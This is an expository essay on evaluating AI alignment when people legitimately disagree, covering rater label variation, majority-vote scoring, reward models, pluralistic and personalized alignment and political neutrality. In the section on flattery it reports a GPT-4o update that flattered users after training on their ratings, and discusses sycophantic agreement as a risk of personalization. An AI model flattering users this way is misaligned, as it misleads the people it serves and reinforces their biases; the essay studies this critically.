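# Evaluating alignment when the correct answer differs from person to person

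## Why the right answer can differ between people

Aligning an AI system means making it behave as people want it to. Most tests of alignment compare the system's output with one correct answer per question, usually the answer that most of the people consulted gave. This works for arithmetic, but people also ask AI systems for advice, jokes, help with a difficult letter, and opinions on whether a comment is offensive. Two sensible people can want different things from the same request. For such requests, an evaluator has to measure how well the system satisfies each person.

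A small example from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows most of the difficulty. Seven people were given a request to complete a rhyme ("Off with your .... Dance Till your ....") and two replies from different language models. Response A opened with a paragraph saying the phrases matched no well-known rhyme, then asked for more details. It offered a couplet about a hat and flat feet and closed with another warning about the missing context. Response B was two short lines: "Off with your shoes, Dance till you lose!"

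All seven people found A more hedged and B more direct, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B. All 21 possible pairs of people therefore agreed about both qualities, while only 11 agreed about which response they preferred. Cao and colleagues separate perception (which response has more of some quality) from prioritization (how much that quality counts). On this reading, the seven perceived these qualities the same way but gave them different weight.

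The pattern holds across the 21 contested cases in Cao and colleagues' human study, where two raters agreed 92.8% of the time about single qualities but 57.6% of the time about which response was better. The second figure is not an estimate of how often people normally agree, because the researchers hand-picked pairs on which language models had disagreed. People also compared the responses on only two or three qualities per case, so a quality that nobody asked about may have decided some votes. For example, Response A kept the word "your" from the second line of the prompt, and Response B dropped it. A larger check with language models as judges makes it less likely that such qualities explain all the disagreement. When two judges had both settled the same 20 or more qualities and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

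Still, as Cao and colleagues put it, "not every disagreement is equally reasonable". In one control case, the task was to reach 1,000 from eight 8s using only addition. One response used multiplication and subtraction, and all seven people preferred the other.

### How a preference becomes part of a system

A rater (many papers say annotator) is a person who judges an item, and a label is that judgment, such as "A is better" or a score of 70. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt that a rater chooses between. After a language model's first round of training on text, developers collect many preference pairs and use them to train a second model, the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict which responses people prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

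In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers B to A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If five people prefer response B and two prefer A, the reward model fits their votes by scoring B about 0.92 higher, the natural logarithm of 5/2. It would fit the same difference if all seven people had identical tastes but wavered, each choosing B five times out of seven. Because the reward model gives each response only one score, it cannot represent which case is true. In both cases, training pushes the language model towards B for everyone, including the two people in the first case who wanted A.

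Dataset builders often remove disagreement between raters before a reward model is trained. Many keep only the label that most raters gave and treat it as the correct answer. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets either have a single rater per item or reduce several raters' labels to one consensus label. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and under a quarter of those cases were caused purely by error. The first release of HelpSteer2 gave only the mean of five raters' scores, so their disagreement could be studied only after a later update added the individual scores.

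Large language models (LLMs) have also taken over much of the judging. An LLM judge scores or compares responses in place of a human. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used LLM judges before 2023, and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked an LLM judge against people. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in human evaluation in research on longer texts. At EMNLP, a large conference, the share of such papers that used it fell from 55% (196 of 355) in 2023 to 41% (376 of 912) in 2025.

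LLM judges have failings that need separate treatment, but even a flawless one would not settle which answer is right in the rhyme example. The 21 models that Cao and colleagues tried also favoured B, by thirteen to eight. Anyone who picks one of those models as the judge also picks, perhaps without noticing, a way of weighing caution against directness.

Personalized alignment is the attempt to make a system's behaviour fit the values and preferences of the person using it. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as tailoring models to individual users' preferences. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the system must adapt within ethical boundaries. This limit matters for evaluation because a system that refuses a user's harmful request has failed that user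 under the first definition but may have succeeded under the second. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) argue for personalized alignment using the example of advice-seeking, where there is often no single correct answer, yet the dominant training methods produce one pattern of behaviour for all users.

### How disagreement came to count as information

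Dataset builders traditionally measured the quality of labels by how much raters agreed. If two raters gave different labels, the builders presumed that at least one was wrong and responded with more training, stricter instructions or a vote.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, attacked this practice, arguing that disagreement "is not noise but signal". They listed seven "myths" of annotation, beginning with the beliefs that each example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Their evidence came from their own work on medical text, in which they asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. One sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and the workers all chose "treats". Another said that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used to control the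 insects that carry typhus. Here the workers divided between "treats" and "prevents". The second sentence is less clear about how antibiotics relate to typhus, and the spread of labels reflected that ambiguity, which a single label would have hidden.

An important objection to using detailed guidelines in a test is that they can raise agreement by making raters give labels they do not believe. For example, one set of annotation rules told raters to assume that geographic relations are static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital.

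Aroyo and Welty went further than the evidence required when they claimed that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". The workers disagreed about what a sentence expressed, but there can still be a fact about whether antibiotics cure typhus. In practice, Aroyo and Welty also didn't treat all disagreement as signal. They marked workers as low quality for consistently differing from the crowd and generally agreeing with no one else. This is a sensible filter against spam, but it could also remove a sincere person with rare views.

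In 2021, Basile, Fell and colleagues applied the argument to evaluation in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, objecting that most tests of language systems still depended on a single "ground truth". Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, supplied the term that much of the field now uses, "human label variation", for differences between raters' labels that are plausible and are not mistakes such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold. Plank still sees sense in asking for one answer where people overwhelmingly agree, as with "Does this image contain a bird?" or "What is the capital of Italy?", but much less sense in doing so for "Is this comment toxic?".

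*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) turned the idea into a research programme called perspectivism, which keeps each rater's labels and treats several of them as valid. It has a weak and a strong form, which papers define slightly differently. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) defines weak perspectivism as only collecting and analysing the separate labels, and strong perspectivism as also using them to train models, test models, or both. Cabitza and colleagues' weak form also allows researchers to collect many labels per item and then reduce them to one by majority vote. A dataset can therefore be called "perspectivist" even if every system is scored against the majority label, so an evaluator should check whether the test itself uses the separate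 labels.

Even researchers who train models on separate labels may not test on them. Plank observed in 2022 that most papers introducing methods for learning from label variation still measured success against a single hard label.

Cabitza and colleagues extend their argument to medicine, describing a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 images and no radiologist agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. This is a good reason to doubt that the majority diagnosis represents any one radiologist. But it doesn't show that the dissenting diagnoses were also correct, since the patient either had the condition or did not. The case for several valid answers is much stronger when the label expresses what a person wants.

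Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading venues, narrowing 30,897 records to 3,042. They describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers still treat human disagreement as technical noise. Xu and colleagues argue for preserving label variation as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title), rather than treating it as noise or signal, because it embodies the plurality of human values. They concede that telling real variation from error remains a practical challenge. This challenge is pressing for evaluators because a test that preserves every label also preserves accidental ones, such as misclicks.

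### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 120 works and sort the causes of disagreement into three groups.

- Data: the item itself supports more than one reading, or lacks the context needed to choose between readings. A short social media post without the conversation around it is a typical case, and the sentence about DDT and typhus is another.
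- Task: the way the evaluator asks the question produces different answers. A fine-grained rating scale, for example, yields more variation than a choice between two options, even if the raters' opinions are the same.
- Rater: people differ in what they bring to the item. In judgments of offensiveness, raters' moral values have a stronger influence than their geographic or cultural background.

The rater group in Xu and Jurgens' taxonomy includes both variation that perspectivists want to keep and variation that everyone wants to remove. It lists moral values and lived experience alongside carelessness, labels chosen to maximize pay, and inconsistency. They cite research across four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Their diagram marks systematic and random variation differently for this reason, but you can't tell from a single label which kind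 produced it.

The causes also interact, and Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that they sometimes cannot be separated cleanly. In the rhyme example, the prompt is ambiguous (the user may want a known verse recalled or a new one made up), the question "which is better?" does not specify a standard, and the raters may differ in how much hedging they tolerate. Any of these could produce a vote of two to five.

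### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose an evaluator tests a system that is meant to judge as one particular rater would. That rater, H1 in Cao et al., is one of the two who preferred the hedged reply to the rhyme. The system predicts B.

The system may have failed to learn what H1 values, and the published votes give this some support. H1 also chose the more cautious response in the cases about setting a reminder, a home workout, care after a tooth extraction, and a rule swapping "yes" and "no". In the workout case, only H1 did. These few hand-picked cases suggest at most a leaning toward caution. In the case about an imagined first painting, H1 and the others all chose the response that most of the LLM judges found less hedged.

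Alternatively, H1 may have misread the prompt or clicked the wrong option, and would choose B on seeing the pair again. In that case, the system correctly predicted H1's preference, even though it didn't match the recorded vote. An evaluator with only one vote per case can't rule this out. The third possibility is that the prompt was ambiguous. If H1 read it as a request for an existing verse and most of the others read it as a request to write a new one, they were judging the responses against different requests, and the evaluator has learned little about anyone's values.

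The evaluator should respond differently in each case, by marking the system down, asking H1 again, or rewriting the item. If the test were scored against the majority label, the evaluator would have no reason to do any of these, because the majority chose B and the system's prediction would count as correct.

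## Choosing whose judgment is the standard

Before collecting any labels, an evaluator has to decide what the system's output should match. The standard could be one answer for everyone, the answer of a particular group, the spread of answers in a population, or each person's own answer. A system can meet one of these standards perfectly and still do poorly on another.

### Four standards applied to one question

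Suppose a user writes, "My uncle keeps posting political things that I find hateful. Should I confront him at dinner on Sunday?" Suppose that, of all the people who might ask this, 50% would want to be told to speak to the uncle privately, 30% to confront him at dinner, and 20% to let it go.

| Standard | What a perfect system does | Its reply about the uncle |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for everyone | Gives every user the reference answer | "Speak to him privately", whoever asks |
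| A group's answer | Gives each member the answer that the group endorses | "Let it go", to users from a community in which most people think the young should not correct their elders |
| The spread of answers in a population | Gives each answer as often as people in the population do | Over 1,000 requests, "privately" about 500 times, "at dinner" 300 times and "let it go" 200 times |
| Each person's own answer | Gives each user the answer that this user would judge best | "At dinner" to someone who values candour above a peaceful meal, "let it go" to someone who lives in the uncle's house |

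Matching the spread seems an odd way to give advice, because each user receives a random draw. If the draw ignores who is asking, users get the advice they wanted 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), compared with 50% if everyone is told to speak privately. The spread makes more sense as a standard when the system's job is to estimate opinion, such as telling a moderator what share of readers would find a comment offensive.

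Even a model that matches the whole population perfectly can be very wrong about the groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a question on which two equally large groups choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Their hypothetical model predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. It correctly predicts that half the population will choose A, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

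Much of the literature describes these choices as kinds of pluralism, using terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024). A model with distributional pluralism matches the spread of answers in a target population, and one with steerable pluralism faithfully reflects a specified perspective, such as a group's. Researchers disagree about whether that perspective can be an individual's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting what one user prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Evaluators can leave the classification open as long as they don't use evidence of one ability to support a claim about the other.

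Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, so its reply about the uncle would make the case for each of the three options. This is a version of the shared standard because every user can receive the same reply. That reply may frustrate a user who wanted a recommendation, and someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

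### Tests for choosing a standard

An evaluator can begin by asking whether the task has one correct answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts labelling tasks by how much they depend on the rater. Counting the words in a document is a "manifest" task with one true answer, so disagreement means somebody made a mistake. Classifying images is a "latent pattern" task, in which guidelines can define the categories well but some images are still ambiguous. Identifying sexist language is a "latent projective" task, in which raters must draw on their own experiences and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll expect several valid labels.

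A single request can contain more than one type of task. If the user also asks whether one of the uncle's posts misquotes a law, everyone should get the same answer to that part, even if the advice about dinner varies.

The evaluator should then find out whether raters have a written rule to apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) calls annotation prescriptive when raters apply one belief set out in guidelines, and descriptive when they express their own beliefs. A platform enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

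In an experiment designed to show the difference between asking raters for their own judgment and asking them to apply set criteria, 60 raters in three groups of 20 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question but had only a short definition of hate speech.

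| What raters had | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most useful part for an evaluator using someone else's dataset. Its raters answered a question that sounded objective, but they agreed no more than raters giving personal opinions and tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views. So if a dataset's raters were given only a one-line definition of "toxic" or "helpful", its labels probably reflect a mixture of personal standards rather than a shared rule.

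High agreement doesn't show that a rule is a good one, as with the rule that geographic relations are static. Kraus and Kroll describe a UCLA project whose raters agreed closely, but under a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as an action crime show.

When the rule belongs to an organization, the evaluator may also need to look at how the system reaches its decisions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well language models follow organizations' decision policies. In one domain, the models were about equally accurate in their final outputs but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the policy, which a test of outputs alone would have missed.

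The choice of standard also depends on whether the answer affects anyone other than the user, and whether the user bears the result. If a filter for offensive comments hides them only from the reader who switched it on, that reader suffers from its mistakes, so the reader's own labels are the right standard. If the filter deletes comments for everybody, the people who wrote them and the other readers are affected too, so the platform needs a rule that all of them can look up.

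These tests give a mixed result for the uncle question. The user has to live with the family afterwards, which favours using the user's own standard for how to weigh candour against peace. But the uncle and the host also have interests. An evaluator could reasonably use a shared standard to judge whether the reply encourages threats or humiliation, and the user's own standard for the rest.

### The case for one standard, and what to do in politics

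A shared standard makes a system predictable. Röttger and colleagues point out that when a belief is written down in guidelines, people can review, challenge and disagree with it. They can't do that with a standard that exists only in one user's ratings. A shared standard can also protect people outside the conversation. The uncle doesn't rate the advice, so a test based only on the user's satisfaction would give a perfect score to a reply that satisfied the user but harmed the uncle.

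A shared standard is hard to apply to contested politics, where adopting the majority's view would mean taking a side. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", meaning that an answer should get as many people as possible on each side to agree that it fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage agreeing on both sides. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral system never changes anybody's mind. A model trained to have no effect on how people vote would have to resist good arguments too, perhaps by hiding information.

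*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for choosing a politically neutral response. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that a response gets from the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule excludes any response if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining responses form the Pareto frontier, and the rule selects the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

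For example, suppose three responses to a question about gun control have approval scores from the two sides of (0.80, 0.40), (0.66, 0.62) and (0.50, 0.50). The third is eliminated because the second scores higher with both sides, even though the third's scores are equal. The second then wins because it has a smaller gap than the first.

The rule can accept a large loss with one side to make the scores more equal. Given only responses scoring (0.90, 0.60) and (0.61, 0.61), it selects the second, which gains 0.01 with one side and loses 0.29 with the other. Stray and colleagues allow for other ways of measuring balance, such as approval in proportion to each side's size, but someone has to choose among them.

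They tested the idea on 20 divisive US issues with 7,434 participants. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one AI response on each. Some responses were the models' defaults, some argued for one side, and some gave a short paragraph to each side. The two-sided format reached maximum equal approval most often, and its average approval differed by less than 5% between the sides. Its approval was also less than 10% below that of responses that took the participant's own side. This is good evidence against the worry that people will accept only an AI that agrees with them. The results for whole formats are more reliable than those for single responses, because only about 19 people rated each of the 1,600 responses.

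The study concerns public policy questions, and Stray and colleagues don't claim that every AI should be neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, and compares ways of doing so on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. Equal approval mostly captures fairness, so a reply could score well on it and still be of little use to someone who has to decide what to do on Sunday.

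### The case for individual standards

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argue that supposedly shared standards already come from particular people. In one dataset they cite, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call the result "implicit personalisation", because the model is fitted to a few crowdworkers following a company's instructions. Explicit personalization would at least fit the model to its user, who could then get advice suited to their own culture and values and have more control over its behavior.

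This is partly an argument for recruiting better raters, which a developer could do while keeping a shared standard. But even with a perfectly representative panel, a system that gives everyone the panel's favourite answer wouldn't help the 20% who want to drop the matter with their uncle.

Xu and colleagues, whose *Selbstzweck* position treats preserving label variation as a goal in itself, would object to discarding those users' labels even if doing so improved the system's measured performance. They accept that some institutions, such as courts, have to reach a single decision. But a court can formally record dissenting opinions, and they suggest that AI systems could likewise document divergent views alongside a decision.

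Keeping separate labels is also practical under any of the four standards, because an evaluator can later work out a majority, a group's answer or a spread from them. The evaluator still has to choose which standard to score against.

### Flattery and the limits of approval

The main objection to individual standards is that people often approve of things that are bad for them or for others. An angry user may give top marks to a reply that says he is right about everything and should humiliate his uncle in front of the family. On a larger scale, OpenAI had to roll back an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users. The commentary *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery would probably have scored well on a test that used the same ratings.

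Kirk and colleagues share this concern, and list over-reliance and the reinforcement of users' biases among the risks of personalization. They propose personalizing within limits, using three tiers. National or international authorities set restrictions that nobody can switch off. The model's provider may add further restrictions or requirements. Users then tailor whatever remains. An evaluator following this scheme would apply a shared standard to the limits and measure fit to the user only within them.

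This deals well with a user who wants help with a crime. It does less about flattery, because telling someone that he is right about his uncle breaks no law and probably no company policy. A provider could add a rule against flattery, but raters would need to recognize it reliably. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides some evidence that they could. Three of its authors labelled replies for "inappropriate agreement" with the user. After discussing the cases on which they first disagreed, they were unanimous on 269 of the 297 items that all three had answered yes or no. Three colleagues can therefore reach a common understanding of flattery, but users may not share it.

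The scheme also doesn't specify which of the user's judgments should count. The user may love the reply on Saturday and by Monday regret having followed it. A Saturday rating measures how appealing the advice was, while a Monday rating also reflects how dinner went, including things the system couldn't have foreseen. Neither is obviously the user's real preference, so the evaluator should decide in advance which one to measure.

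Companies' published measures of alignment may not cover how well a model fits the individual user. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke failures. None of its headings refers to a measure of fit to the user.

### Who may speak for the user

Once an evaluator has chosen an individual standard, the user is the obvious person to supply the labels, because the user knows what the request meant. Kirk and colleagues quote the developers of an earlier OpenAI model, who conceded that their raters hadn't written the prompts and might have misjudged what users intended. The user's label measures what that user preferred at the time of asking, given the information they had.

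A similar person's label measures what someone who shares certain traits with the user prefers. This can be the right measure for a group standard, as in a project Röttger and colleagues mention, where women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. But it works as a substitute for a particular user's label only if the shared traits are the ones that matter. Wu and Bodhwani warn that people within a demographic group can differ substantially, and they recommend using demographic attributes to define and audit a population rather than to presume what its members think.

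A rater who tries to judge a reply as the user would is guessing, and the guess may reflect real insight, a stereotype or the rater's own taste. The guess is more useful if the user has left instructions, such as "keep it short and don't tell me to apologize", because the rater can check whether the reply follows them. This is prescriptive annotation with a rule written by the user. Without instructions, the evaluator should compare the rater's guesses with some of the user's own labels before relying on the guesses.

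A claim that a system fits individual users has to be tested against those users' own labels, and any substitute for those labels has to be checked against them. Other claims can rest on other people's labels. Stray and colleagues took their prompts from Reddit posts and had strangers rate the replies, which was appropriate because they wanted to know whether people on both sides would approve. Those ratings can't show whether the original posters would have been satisfied.

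## What a majority label hides

Many evaluators collect labels from several people and then take a vote. The case for voting is strong when a question has one true answer. Suppose five raters each have an 80% chance of finding that answer and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.48%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 40.96%
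- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.77%

If raters independently answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the majority vote of five raters is correct 94.2% of the time, and that of eleven is correct 98.8% of the time. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful posts about US elections, relies on this reasoning. It cites a proof that label error falls exponentially as workers are added, and takes the majority vote of three people as the truth about each post. It also recommends voting for subjective tasks, where the same arithmetic can instead give the chance that the vote matches the more common opinion.

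Suppose instead that raters make no mistakes, but the same fifth of people always want answer B and everyone else wants A. A rater drawn at random still chooses A 80% of the time, so the majority still chooses A 94.2% of the time with five raters and 98.8% of the time with eleven. For people who want B, going from five raters to eleven lowers the chance that the majority label is right from 5.8% to 1.2%.

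### Five people and ten preference pairs

The table below shows five people's choices on ten preference pairs. Assume that each person would make the same choices if asked again.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Agrees with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | **B** | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | 90% |
| Person 2 | A | A | A | A | A | **A** | B | B | B | B | 90% |
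| Person 3 | A | **B** | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | 90% |
| Person 4 | A | A | A | A | A | B | **A** | B | B | B | 90% |
| Person 5 | **B** | A | **B** | **B** | **B** | B | B | **A** | **A** | **A** | 30% |
| Majority | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | |

A system that always gives the majority label scores 100% against the majority labels but only 78% (39 of 50) against the individual labels. It scores 90% for each of persons 1 to 4 and 30% for person 5. No system that gives everyone the same answer can beat 78%, because the majority label matches the most people on every pair.

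Suppose the developer changes the system to give person 5 their own answers and everyone else still gets the majority label. The system now matches 46 of the 50 individual labels, or 92%. But its score against the majority labels falls from 100% to 86%, because the seven answers changed to suit person 5 count as errors, and a developer who trusted that score would undo the improvement.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) prove in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that scoring against a majority label can mislead whenever people's labels are valid judgments rather than attempts to identify a single correct answer. If 60% of people would answer yes to every question, a system that always answers yes agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It matches the majority label of a three-person panel 65% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the panel grows.

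Scoring against majority labels can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes to one question and 40% would answer yes to each of two others. A system that always answers yes agrees with people 57% of the time, and one that always answers no agrees 43% of the time. Against the majority labels of a very large panel, the yes system scores 33% and the no system 67%. Resnick and colleagues advise evaluators to "average the scores, don't score against the average label". Averaging corrects the overall score, but an evaluator still needs the five separate scores to notice person 5.

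### How often raters split, and over what

The earlier figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. The paper also examines why the raters disagreed.

In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a preference slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this standard, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

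The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the raters seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| How to read an ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
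| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other left the choice to the recipient's taste in 53 words. Sensible people could prefer either response.

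The table is weaker evidence about careless raters than the "fewer than a quarter" figure suggests. The last category covers hallucinations and other faults in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently. The table has no row for raters who clicked the wrong button. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so someone reading the pair afterwards could easily mistake a misclick for a difference in taste. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

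In the hate speech data from *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), 73% of the pairs of raters who labelled a borderline post differently had still highlighted substantially overlapping words as their evidence. These raters seem to have noticed the same thing but differed on where hate speech begins, which gives some reason to think that inattention isn't the main reason raters disagree.

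A single winner can also hide that most people would have accepted another answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, instead of asking which was best. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts at least two of them accepted more than one response. The paper gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers.

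Chua and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of coexisting cultural perspectives, but the 79% figure doesn't establish this. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The study does show that people often accept several answers, which a forced choice between responses can't record.

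The majority label also depends on who votes. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts label each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Some of this disagreement would occur even if experts and crowdworkers had the same mix of tastes, since each "majority" is only two people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models of different demographic groups' labels with a model of the overall majority's. Most groups had rules that picked out items the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe.

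### Reward models trained on divided votes

In principle, a reward model trained on every rater's label could learn a smaller gap between the two scores for pairs that raters disagree on. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on both datasets, once with the majority labels and once with all the individual labels, and evaluating them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset.

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning when raters had agreed and 80% when they had diverged. Training on all the labels lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident in both cases without learning which pairs were controversial. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on all the labels was slightly more confident when raters had agreed (72%) than when they had diverged (68%), as it should be.

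Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict an average score and a spread for each response. On MultiPref, it predicted raters' choices as well as the ordinary model did (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one pair that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, it would identify the disputed pair about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. The gain is modest and only helps a developer find controversial pairs, not predict which response person 5 would want.

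They suggest that general tests of capability should use only pairs on which raters largely agree, because LLM judges pick a winner about as often on divided pairs as on agreed ones. This would keep tests from marking down one of two valid answers. But dropping every pair on which anyone preferred the losing response would remove all ten pairs in the five-person table.

### An early attempt to count the cost

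In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much scoring against majority labels inflates a classifier's apparent performance. To separate stable disagreement between raters from occasional mistakes, they defined a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times.

The method estimates how often raters depart from their primary labels by looking at items that the same person labelled twice. If a rater departs with probability p each time, the two labels will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In one group of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of about 17.6%. Gordon and colleagues then correct the vote. If 60% of the labels for such a comment are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is:

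(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 65%

Their main example was a classifier for toxic comments, built with a popular design from a public competition. Its ROC AUC, roughly the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, was 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the estimated primary labels. Its recall, the share of toxic labels it caught, fell from 83% to 50%.

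They also calculated what a system would score if it predicted every majority label perfectly. It would match 62.6% of primary labels on the credibility of news articles, 79.5% on adult content, 91.1% on everyday images, and 99.7% on which meaning of a word a sentence uses. No model that gives everyone the same answer can exceed these limits, though the limit barely matters for tasks like word meaning.

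The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. On comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, the correction brought measured accuracy only 27% closer to the value calculated from their repeated labels. The credibility figure comes from only 50 articles.

### How many raters a system is worth

A score of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people predict each other's labels. Resnick and colleagues propose a measure called rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of human raters whose combined labels predict the next rater's label as well as the system does.

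To calculate rater equivalence for the five-person table, we hold out one person's label on each pair and predict it by majority vote among some of the others, breaking ties at random. On average, one rater predicts another's label correctly 58% of the time, and a panel of three or four does so 75% of the time. The majority-label system scores 78%, which beats a panel of four, the largest possible with five people, so its rater equivalence is "at least 4".

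This is impressive for persons 1 to 4, but not for person 5. The measure compares the system with other people, who also predict person 5 badly. Calculated for person 5 alone, the system is still worth three raters, because a panel of three others also gets only 30% of person 5's choices right, while tossing a coin would get 50%. Resnick and colleagues recommend separate calculations for groups whose judgments may differ, but a separate calculation can still look good, as it does for person 5, if the raters on the panel don't share the preferences of the people being predicted.

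The measure is more useful for showing how many raters a system's evidence is worth on average. Resnick and colleagues applied it to images posted on Reddit, treating the image with more net upvotes as the one people would prefer. Most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes, yet the vote totals were worth only 2.39 raters. A classifier of news credibility was worth 0.48 raters, while a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia was worth 4.24 before the researchers calibrated its probabilities and 7.63 after.

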